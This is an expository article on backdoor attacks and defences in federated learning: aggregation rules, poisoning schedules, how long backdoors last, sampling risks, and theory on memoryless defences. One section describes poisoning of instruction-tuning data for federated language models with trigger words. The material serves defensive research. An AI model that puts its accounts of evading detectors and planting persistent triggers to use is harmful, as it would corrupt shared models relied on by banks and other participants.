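# Defending federated learning against backdoors over the whole training run

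## Federated training, backdoors and the points where a defence can act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server then combines the clients' changes. The Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since photos and typed messages make good training data but people have good reasons not to upload them.

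The same arrangement stops the server from checking the data. A client that trains on falsified records looks to the server much like an honest client with unusual records, and backdoor attacks exploit this similarity.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them. In each round, the server picks a random subset of the clients, a step called client sampling, and sends them the current shared model, called the global model. Each client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. The difference between the model a client returns and the model it received is that client's update. The server then combines the updates into one change to the global model, a step called aggregation. The next round starts from the changed model, usually with different clients.

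The standard aggregation rule, federated averaging, takes the mean of the updates and weights each client by how many training examples it has. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $S_t$ the set of sampled clients, $n_k$ the number of examples that client $k$ holds, $\Delta_t^k$ its update, and $\eta$ the server learning rate.

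Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three banks are the clients. Bank A has 100 records and sends an update of +0.10. Bank B also has 100 records and sends +0.20. Bank C has 200 records and sends −0.05. With $\eta = 1$, the weighted mean of the updates is (100 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20 − 200 × 0.05) / 400 = 0.05, so the new parameter is 0.55. A real model has millions of parameters, and the server does this calculation for each one.

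The banks report their own record counts, so B can raise the mean to about 0.15 by claiming 1,000 records instead of 100. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every client equal weight.

How often a client takes part depends on the setting, and this matters a great deal to any defence that judges clients by their past behaviour. Sun and colleagues suggest that ten million phones or more is realistic, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. With ten million phones and 1,000 per round, a given phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, so over a run of several hundred rounds most phones never take part and hardly any do so twice. A consortium of a dozen banks, by contrast, could include every member in every round.

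Client datasets also tend to differ systematically, because each reflects one user's habits or one bank's customers. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by dividing a collection of handwritten digits among 100 clients so that most had examples of only two digits. With ten clients participating in each round, an image-recognition network took over 200 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with about 20 when the data were shuffled before being divided. The bigger problem for a defender is that honest updates point in different directions when the data differ, which makes a malicious update harder to distinguish from them.

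Updates can leak private data. In a language model with a separate parameter for each word, the parameters that changed show which words a user typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. Secure aggregation suits federated averaging, which needs only sums. However, *CQSA* (2026) points out that a server is less likely to spot a bad update if it cannot see individual ones.

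### The loan example, and two measures of success

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which banks train a shared model to predict whether an applicant's loan will end as "Paid Off" or "Charged Off", the lender's term for a debt it has written off. A malicious bank alters some of its own training records, setting the number of mortgage accounts to 10 and the label to "Charged Off" regardless of the loan's actual outcome. It trains on these along with its ordinary records and submits the resulting update.

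If the attack works, the finished model treats most applicants correctly but marks those with ten mortgage accounts as bad risks. Rival banks that rely on it turn away customers who would have repaid, and the attacker can lend to them instead. Nobody has to tamper with an application, because some applicants really do have ten mortgage accounts. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), calls this kind of trigger "semantic". It calls a trigger "artificial" if someone must add it to the input when the model is used, such as a sticker on a road sign.

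An attack that merely ruined the model would show up in any accuracy test. A backdoor is harder to find because the defender usually does not know what the trigger is, and researchers therefore report two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that get the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

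To measure the ASR here, a tester could take 200 records of people who repaid, set the mortgage count to 10 in each and run the model on them. If the model classifies 180 of them as "Charged Off", the ASR is 90%. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both numbers to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without losing much accuracy.

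The attack success rate (ASR) can be high even when the model has no backdoor. Dao and colleagues tested an attack that optimises its trigger against the current global model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ASR was as high as 60% before any client had poisoned anything. An ASR of 60% under a defence can therefore mean that a backdoor survived, or only that the trigger also causes errors in a clean model.

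### How one update moves a mean, and rules that limit it

Averaging dilutes a poisoned update, but the attacker can compensate by scaling the update up. Suppose five equally weighted clients send updates of 0.06, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 for some parameter. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 0.10. If the fifth client is malicious and wants a mean of 1.00, the five updates must add up to 5.00. The other four add up to 0.36, so it sends 4.64. The median stays at 0.10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved the general version in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). If the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one client that knows the others' updates can make the result any vector it likes. They call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything.

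The median is the simplest replacement for the mean. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value separately for each parameter. They also analyse the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end also gives 0.10.

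The geometric median treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. It is the point $z$ that minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$, the weighted sum of straight-line distances to the clients' points $w_k$. The mean minimises squared distances, so a remote point moves it much further. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a classical bound. If corrupted clients hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, with $\theta$ below one half, the distance from any reference point to the geometric median is at most $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times the distance from that point to the farthest honest client. The factor is 2.25 at 10% corruption and 6 at 40%. The bound scales with how far apart the honest clients are, so non-IID data loosen it even when the number of attackers stays the same.

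Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects a single update instead of averaging. With $n$ clients of which up to $f$ may be Byzantine, the server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, with $f = 1$, each update is scored against its two nearest neighbours, and the server keeps 0.10. The guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$ and honest updates that scatter randomly around one true direction. *FedSurrogate* (2026) points out that when honest clients' data vary widely, ordinary variation resembles an attack and the guarantee no longer holds.

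Norm clipping limits an update's norm, which is its overall length. The server replaces $\Delta$ by $\Delta / \max(1, \lVert \Delta \rVert / M)$, which shrinks any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $M = 0.15$, the malicious update of 4.64 shrinks to 0.15 and the mean becomes 0.102. The server can also add a little random noise to the result to blur any malicious change that remains. Sun and colleagues tested both methods on digits from 3,383 writers, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but combining that limit with a small amount of Gaussian noise, far less than a formal privacy guarantee would need, also helped.

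These rules have a mixed record against backdoors. Dao and colleagues tested a fixed-pattern trigger on CIFAR-10, once with all the attackers scaling up their updates in a single round and once with unscaled poisoning spread over 300 rounds. The trimmed mean cut the ASR of the single-round attack from 99.4% to 0.8%, but the spread-out attack reached 82.6%, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. Krum showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 75.8% for the single-round attack and 5.1% for the spread-out one. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) also finds that Krum and the trimmed mean do not stop strong targeted backdoors in models that detect network intrusions. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the update Krum chooses points, on average, roughly the way honest training would go, but a model can follow that direction and become accurate while still picking up a backdoor.

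### Where in a run a defence can act

The basic rules all sit at or near the aggregation step. A full run offers six places to intervene, in this order:

1. During local training, on the clients' own machines. The method FLIP changes the training that honest clients run, so that the updates they return work against the backdoor.
2. Before aggregation, when the server has the individual updates and has not yet combined them. DeepSight, an anomaly detector, filters out updates that look suspicious.
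3. During aggregation, where the server can use the geometric median in place of the mean.
4. After aggregation, when the server has a new global model and has not yet sent it out. CRFL clips the norm of the whole model and adds noise to it.
5. Between rounds, when the server can carry information forward. FoolsGold compares clients' accumulated past updates and gives less weight to clients whose histories are too alike.
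6. After training ends. A server with a small set of clean data can fine-tune the model on it, that is, train it a little further, to remove a backdoor.

The last of these is difficult in federated learning. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) applied an unmodified fine-tuning method from centralised training and found that its high learning rate often wrecked the federated model. Fine-tuning also needs clean data, and federated learning exists because the server is not supposed to have any.

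Clipping can belong to more than one stage. Sun and colleagues clip each client's update before aggregation, whereas CRFL clips the aggregated model. FoolsGold is also hard to place, because it uses what the server stored between rounds to act on the weights in the current one. Zhou and colleagues class it as a method that works before aggregation, and Dao and colleagues as one that works during it. The median and Krum are memoryless defences, which use only the updates received in the current round. FoolsGold, by contrast, is a history-based defence, which keeps information about clients or models from earlier rounds and uses it later. The original design of federated learning kept no such record, and McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store an update once the server had applied it.

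### Two meanings of "whole process"

Papers divide the server's work in a round into phases before, during and after aggregation. *FAROS* (2026) sorts defences by these phases, which Zhou and colleagues label ex-ante, ex-durante and ex-post. They call their own method "whole-process", meaning that it acts in all three phases of each aggregation: it reweights clients, takes a robust average, and then clips and adds noise. The phrase could equally mean all rounds of the run, from the first local training to any repair of the finished model.

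A defence can act in every phase without tracking clients across rounds, or track them while acting in only one phase. A server might filter the updates, take their median, clip the result and then discard everything it saw. This covers every phase, but the server cannot detect a client that misbehaves slightly in each of forty rounds. Another server might keep a record of every client but use it only when setting weights before aggregation. The method of Zhou and colleagues partly does both, because its reweighting step compares clients' updates from earlier rounds as well as the current one.

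"Post-aggregation" is similarly ambiguous. Dao and colleagues use it for a step such as clipping the model once the server has aggregated, while Nguyen and colleagues use it for repair after the entire training process. From here on, "after aggregation" refers to a single round and "after training" to the end of the run. "Whole process" can mean all phases of each aggregation or all rounds of the run, so we specify which each time.

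## How a backdoor enters over many rounds

An attacker who controls a few clients must choose which rounds to poison and how strongly to poison each one. The schedule also depends on chance, because the server picks the clients. Dao and colleagues found that papers test different schedules. In a "single-shot" test, a malicious client poisons one round with a scaled-up update. In a "fixed-frequency" test, a malicious client takes part once every set number of rounds, and in a "multi-shot" test, all the malicious clients take part in every round of a given window. Most of the papers they list use only one of the three schedules, so a defence with good results may not have been tested against the other two.

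### Four schedules from the server's side

The signs a server could notice depend on the schedule. These descriptions assume that the server receives each client's update separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

In the simplest schedule, the attacker submits a single scaled-up update near convergence. Honest updates largely cancel one another late in training, so this one update can move the model a long way. It has a much larger norm than the others in that round, unless the attacker has kept it within the normal range. Records from the whole run add little evidence, because they contain only one unusual update from one client, which may never return.

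If a malicious client changes the model only slightly in each round, its poisoned updates lie within the spread of the honest ones, so the server has no outlier to reject in any single round. Over the run, though, these updates keep moving the model in the same direction. A server that added up each client's updates might detect this, but an honest client with unusual data also moves the model steadily in one direction.

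In intermittent poisoning, a malicious client attacks in some rounds and behaves honestly in others. *EnCAgg* (2026), a defence against attacks that degrade the whole model, assumes that malicious clients decide in each round whether to poison or to send a genuine update and gain trust. Even a perfect detector would then find nothing in many rounds. The client's record over the run is mostly clean, so a server that averages it could easily rate the client as honest.

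An attacker can also divide the work among several clients. In the well-known distributed backdoor attack, the attacker cuts a trigger into parts, such as four small blocks of pixels. Each malicious client trains on one part, and the attacker uses the full pattern only on the finished model. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, note that a lone client must inject more poisoned data to have an effect, which makes it easier to detect. When several clients share the work, a single round contains a few slightly unusual updates, and no client builds up much of a suspicious record over the run. The evidence is in the group's updates, which may be more alike than separate datasets would explain.

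Researchers disagree about which poisoning schedule is realistic. Wehbi and colleagues consider repeated poisoning the realistic case and think replacing the model in a single round without detection usually takes privileged access. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, prefer the single-shot setting, because a server that samples at random will rarely pick the same few malicious clients round after round. The answer probably depends on how often clients take part. A phone may be selected once or never, while a malicious bank in a small consortium can poison the model a little in every round.

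### Single and repeated attacks in the 2018 experiments

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared single and repeated attacks under plain averaging on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The second was next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 83,293 clients and 100 per round. Here the attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. Malicious clients scaled up their updates so that they would survive the averaging. The baseline attacks poisoned only the training data and did not scale the updates.

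In the single-shot test, one malicious client took part in one round, and 95 clean rounds followed. The ASR reached almost 100% immediately and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy did not drop. The baseline, by contrast, failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. With the single-shot attack, even a fairly poor word-prediction backdoor, triggered by a common phrase, stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. The ASR of the image backdoors dipped after the attack and then recovered, so a test a few rounds after the attack could have understated the danger. However, the image results come from a narrow test set of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs.

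For repeated attacks, the researchers varied the share of clients the attacker controlled and averaged the ASR over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a baseline attacker with 20%. In word prediction, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, reached a mean ASR of 50%. According to the results section, the baseline needed 2.5% of the clients for a similar effect, or about 2,080, but the paper's introduction gives the number as 400.

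The word-prediction result is better evidence of how long backdoors last than of what repeated attacks achieve. With eight malicious clients among 83,293 and 100 sampled per round, the server picks a malicious client about once in 104 rounds. A typical run of 100 rounds therefore contained about one attack round, so a mean of 50% is possible only if the backdoor survives long after that round. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a single malicious client took part in about ten of the 100 rounds.

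Timing also made a large difference to how long a backdoor lasted. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that early honest updates are large and share a direction, so they overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor. They add that operators often keep training a model after it has converged and gone into use. An attacker who misses one chance may therefore get another later, when backdoors last longer.

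### How long a backdoor lasts

Later studies measure the fading directly. *Chameleon* (2023) uses the "lifespan" of a backdoor, which counts the rounds from the last poisoned one until the ASR falls below a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues instead report the ASR a fixed number of rounds after the attack. They compared the distributed attack with a variant of their own, which trains on every combination of the trigger's parts, for 100 clients with 10 per round. After 120 further rounds, the following ASR remained:

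| Task | Distributed attack | Variant with all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 64.64% | 99.52% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 70.72% | 79.52% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.95% | 57.78% |

The same distributed attack lost almost all its effect on traffic signs but kept most of it on CIFAR-10, so a defender cannot assume that a backdoor will fade within a standard number of rounds.

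Besides their triggers, the two attacks differ in their numbers of clients and rounds. Liu and colleagues call both single-shot because each malicious client submits only one poisoned update, but the distributed attack used four clients in four rounds and the variant used 14 clients in 14 rounds. To separate the effects, they reran the distributed attack with the same total amount of poison spread over 14 rounds. With the original four clients, the backdoor lasted longer on all three tasks. Spreading the poison over 14 clients as well had no consistent effect. Using more rounds therefore appears to help an attacker by itself, even when the total amount of poison stays the same.

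*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared continuous with intermittent poisoning. Four agencies trained a model to spot incidents such as assaults in surveillance video, and every agency took part in every round. One agency relabelled incidents filmed in low light as normal, so that darkness became the trigger. Under plain averaging, continuous poisoning reached a mean peak ASR of 77.1% and reduced main-task accuracy by 7.51 percentage points. Intermittent poisoning reached 56.7% and reduced accuracy by only 1.66 points, less than the 2 to 3 points by which it fluctuated anyway.

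The intermittent backdoor could also last longer. In one configuration under plain averaging, its ASR took 250 rounds after the attack to settle below 25%, compared with 53 rounds for the continuous backdoor. However, Kaur and colleagues judged stealth only by the loss of accuracy, so a server that compared the four agencies' updates might have noticed something unusual. Part of the 56.7% may be ordinary error, since a clean model also misses some incidents in the dark.

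Expelling every malicious client does not necessarily remove the backdoor from the model. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a test on CIFAR-10 with FLAME, a defence that keeps the largest group of similar updates. Malicious clients took part for 400 rounds, after which only honest clients trained the model. The ASR of two older backdoors then declined gradually, but the ASR of the paper's own attack, which keeps adjusting its trigger during training, stayed high. The paper attributes this to the adjusted trigger and to keeping the backdoor separate from the main task.

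### Rounds with a malicious majority

Many robust rules need an honest majority among the updates they combine. If six of ten updates are malicious, the attacker can put the median anywhere. Even when most clients are honest, the server samples only some of them in each round, and most of those sampled can be malicious.

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random in each round. The probability that at least six of the ten are malicious is

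$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.0039$$

Each numerator is the number of ways to draw $k$ malicious and $10-k$ honest clients, and the denominator is the number of possible samples. The probability of a malicious majority in any one round is therefore about 0.4%. Over 500 rounds, the probability of at least one such round is $1 - (1 - 0.0039)^{500}$, or about 86%, and the average number is about two.

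Some guarantees fail well before malicious clients reach a majority. Krum's condition, $2f + 2 < n$, allows at most three Byzantine clients among ten. By the same calculation, a sample has an 11% chance of containing four or more, so the condition would be violated in about 55 of 500 rounds.

Larger samples help a great deal. If the server picks 20 clients instead of 10, the probability of a malicious majority somewhere in the 500 rounds falls from 86% to about 4%. At 40 or more it is zero, since there are only 20 malicious clients. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sample size that is enough for a population of any size. If a share $\beta$ of all clients is Byzantine and the honest majority has to hold in all $T$ rounds with probability $p$, it suffices to sample

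$$\hat{n} \ge \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\tfrac12, \beta)} + 2$$

clients, with the fraction rounded up. Here $D(\tfrac12, \beta) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{2\beta} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{2(1-\beta)}$ measures how far $\beta$ is from one half. For 20% Byzantine clients, 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives 57 clients. The number of rounds enters only through a logarithm, so ten times as many rounds would require only about ten more clients per round. A phone network that samples 1,000 devices at a time has little to fear from bad draws at this level of corruption. They matter for the many deployments and experiments that sample ten.

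Sampling too few clients per round has proved dangerous in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, and found that training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) used 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and sampled each with a probability of 10%, for an average of 2.5 participants per round. Methods that combined only the current round's updates collapsed in the first pass over the data, even with a robust rule in place of the mean. However, both papers study attacks on the model's accuracy rather than backdoors.

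The evidence for backdoors comes from *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence that keeps a trust score for each client. The researchers first reran existing defences in the settings of earlier papers, but sampled clients at random. The ASR rose gradually over the run and jumped in rounds where malicious clients outnumbered honest ones. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a visible trigger reached an ASR of 89% against FLAME. The researchers also report that MESAS, another recent defence, worked well when honest clients always outnumbered malicious ones but poorly under random sampling.

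Ali and colleagues made 45 of their 100 clients malicious and sampled ten per round. About a quarter of rounds then have a malicious majority, compared with one in 250 when 20 clients are malicious. Their experiment links the jumps to these rounds, but it does not show how much damage two such rounds in 500 would do. The single-shot results from 2018 suggest that one round can be enough to implant a backdoor, at least under plain averaging and late in training. The slow rise between the jumps means that a backdoor can also enter without a malicious majority.

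### Poisoned data in honest clients' hands

All the schedules so far rely on malicious clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies an attack without them. Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good answers, which clients often take from public or crowdsourced collections. An attacker can publish poisoned examples there and wait for clients to pick them up. Those clients follow the protocol faithfully and do not know that the examples are poisoned.

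The researchers fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on question-answering data from ten clients over 100 rounds. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string of letters such as "cf". When the poisoned examples were spread evenly over all clients, poisoning 2% of the examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%, and from 6% upwards the ASR levelled off near 95%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

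The backdoor's success depended on how many clients held poisoned examples, as well as on the total amount of poison. Another experiment kept the share of poisoned examples at 10% and varied the number of clients that held any. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 1% when one client in ten was affected and exceeded 60% when four in ten were. Averaging diluted the effect of a single poisoned client, but the effects of several added up.

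They then tested three defences: Krum; FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates; and FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before robust aggregation. As long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed kept the ASR close to zero. Under FoundationFL it rose gradually, as it did with no defence. Once affected clients were in the majority, all three failed. In the abstract, they call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong for Krum and FreqFed when fewer than half the clients are affected. But if a server samples a few clients at random, affected clients can form a majority in some rounds even when they are a minority overall.

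Zhao and colleagues also tracked the backdoor's strength during training. They estimated a "backdoor direction" $v$ as the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients, scaled to length one. They then split each aggregated update $\Delta$ into the part along $v$ and the rest:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_v(\Delta) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \text{Proj}_v(\Delta) \rVert^2}$$

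This "backdoor signal-to-noise ratio" rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. The proposed explanation is that the decline begins once the model has learned the backdoor. Triggered examples then produce little error, so they hardly change the update, and affected clients start to look like clean ones. A server that begins checking updates late in the run could therefore find nothing unusual in them, even though the model already has the backdoor. The server also could not use the ratio to detect the attack, because computing $v$ requires knowing which clients have poisoned data.

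The main experiments used only ten clients with similar data, and the researchers did not test a defence that keeps records over time. Such a defence would struggle if the poison had reached every client, because all the clients would have similar histories and none would have misbehaved. The paper suggests having clients screen their own training data to catch the poison where it enters.

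## Why a defence without memory can be beaten, and what single-round checks still catch

An attacker who poisons a little in every round relies on small changes adding up before anyone notices. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that such an attack can defeat any rule that does not connect a client's updates across rounds. But their proof is about the model's accuracy, and only part of it applies to backdoors. Several detectors published since 2024 that check each round separately have kept the attack success rate (ASR) of many backdoor attacks close to zero.

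### The lower bound for memoryless rules

The proof assumes that $n$ clients jointly minimise a loss $f(x)$, where $x$ is the vector of model parameters. In every round, each client sends the server a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, estimated from a small random batch of data. All clients draw their data from the same distribution, so honest gradients differ only through random noise with variance at most $\sigma^2$. A fixed share $\delta$ of the clients is Byzantine and sees everything the honest clients compute.

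An algorithm is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the senders' names are shuffled separately in each round. Every memoryless rule has this property, including the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum, because the server does not use the names again in later rounds. A rule that remembers last round's aggregate but not who contributed to it is also permutation-invariant. To fall outside the theorem, a defence must link one client's gradients from different rounds.

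For any permutation-invariant algorithm, Karimireddy and colleagues show that there is a problem on which the result $x_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^\star) \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

The left side is the expected gap between the loss the algorithm reaches and the lowest possible loss, which occurs at $x^\star$. On the right, $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\Omega$ omits a constant factor. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, so longer training does not close the gap. Doubling either the number of malicious clients or the noise variance doubles the bound.

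The proof constructs two cases that the server cannot tell apart. Both have 100 clients, with $\mu = \sigma = 1$. In the clean case, every client is honest and the loss is $x^2/2 - 0.2x$, which is lowest at $x = 0.2$. Each client's gradient is $x - 5$ with a probability of 4% and $x$ otherwise, which averages to the correct value, $x - 0.2$. In the attacked case, the loss is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$, and the 76 honest clients always send $x$. The 24 malicious clients imitate the clean case by having about four of them send $x - 5$ in each round, with the same random variation in that number.

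The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so a permutation-invariant algorithm must give the same answer. Its best answer is the halfway value, 0.1, which is wrong in both. A server that recorded which client sent each number would soon be able to distinguish the cases. After 100 rounds, every client in the clean case has sent the odd value about four times, while in the attacked case 24 clients have sent it about 17 times each and the other 76 have never sent it.

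The theorem requires $\delta n \ge 4(1 + \ln t)$ so that there are enough malicious clients to keep up the imitation. Then 24 malicious clients are enough for 148 rounds, and 40 are enough for about 8,000.

### How small shifts add up

A simpler calculation shows why a defence needs to look at more than one round. Suppose that honest updates along one direction scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 1, independently in each round, and that a malicious client shifts its update by 0.3. Among 100 honest clients, the largest value in a single round is typically about 2.5 above the correct one, so the malicious client does not stand out.

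If a defence adds up each client's updates over 100 rounds, the malicious shifts total 30. Honest noise partly cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The malicious client's total is then 3 standard deviations away from the correct total, and after 400 rounds it would be 6 away.

The model accumulates the shifts too. If 20 of 100 clients each add 0.3, the mean moves by 0.06 per round, or 6 over 100 rounds if nothing pushes it back. The noise in the mean adds up to only about 1 over the same period. The attack therefore produces evidence as it takes effect, but only someone who adds up each client's updates separately can see it. Even then, a real server does not know in advance which direction to examine, and in a model with millions of parameters the attacker has a huge number of directions to choose from.

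### Worker momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues let the clients do most of the remembering. They call clients "workers", and the method worker momentum. A round runs as follows:

1. The server sends out the current model.
2. Each honest client $i$ computes a gradient $g_i$ and updates a running average, $m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)g_i + \beta m_i$. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade from the average.
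3. The client sends $m_i$ instead of $g_i$.
4. The server combines these averages with a robust rule and moves the model accordingly.

Averaging cancels much of the honest clients' noise before the server receives anything. In the example, it multiplies their standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ in the long run. With $\beta = 0.9$, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.23, so a constant shift of 0.3 amounts to 1.3 standard deviations. With $\beta = 0.99$, it falls to 0.07, and the same shift amounts to 4.2. But the longer average builds up slowly. Starting from zero, the shift amounts to about 2.9 standard deviations after 100 rounds and takes several hundred rounds to reach 4.2.

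A malicious client can ignore the instructions and send whatever it likes. The method still helps because it brings the honest clients' updates closer together, so a malicious update has to be closer to them to avoid detection. To remain only 0.3 standard deviations away when $\beta = 0.99$, the malicious client would have to cut its shift from 0.3 to about 0.02 of the original standard deviation.

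For the robust rule in step 4, the paper proposes centred clipping. Ordinary norm clipping limits how far an update may lie from zero, whereas this method limits how far it may lie from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

The server shortens any difference longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then adds the mean of the differences to $v$. Suppose the previous aggregate $v$ is 0.10, $\tau$ is 0.05, and five clients send 0.06, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and a malicious 4.64. The differences from $v$ are −0.04, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 4.54. The server shortens the last to 0.05, and the new aggregate is 0.102.

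Centred clipping also avoids a problem that median-like rules have even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. The median, the geometric median and Krum favoured the most common kinds of gradient, so the model learned only the two largest classes and its accuracy was about 75%.

With worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the true gradient falls roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{(\sigma^2/T)(1/n + \delta)}$ over $T$ rounds. It therefore approaches zero, and training converges to a point where the loss is flat. For centred clipping, the proof covers at most 10% malicious clients. Its error bound contains a constant of 4,000, so the guarantee is better evidence of the trend than of the size of the error in a real run.

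The experiments went beyond 10% malicious clients. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and tried four attacks on its accuracy, none of which planted a backdoor. Eleven clients were malicious in one attack and five in each of the others. Two of the attacks, "a little is enough" and "inner-product manipulation", hide small perturbations within the noise of honest updates. Without momentum, "a little is enough" noticeably lowered the accuracy under every robust rule, including centred clipping, so remembering the last aggregate was not enough by itself. Momentum generally improved all the rules. With it, centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of an unattacked run under both of the hidden attacks.

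### How far the result reaches

Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study. A model can miss the lowest loss by $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ without having a backdoor, or reach the lowest loss on ordinary data and still have one. The lower bound therefore does not prove that a memoryless defence will let a backdoor in, and the convergence proof does not show that momentum will keep one out.

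The argument about indistinguishable cases carries over to backdoors. If the poisoned updates in a round look exactly like updates that honest clients might have sent, a rule that ignores who sent each update must treat both alike. But a backdoor attacker may not always be able to make them look the same. In the proof, a malicious client only has to copy a number that honest clients sometimes send. A backdoor update must also teach the model to connect a trigger with an output, which may leave a trace among the update's millions of values. The theorem also assumes that the server learns only from the clients' gradients. With enough clean data of its own, a server could estimate the true gradient and tell the two cases in the proof apart.

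The positive result depends on the same clients staying malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the set of malicious clients can change each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory, and none converges to the optimum. They suggest registering participants so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names. This is workable for a consortium of banks, but it does not help against someone who controls thousands of real phones and uses each once, because no phone then has a history to examine.

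Non-IID data cause a more common problem, because an honest bank with unusual customers could also be 3 standard deviations away after 100 rounds. Averaging over time removes batch-to-batch noise but not the differences between clients' datasets.

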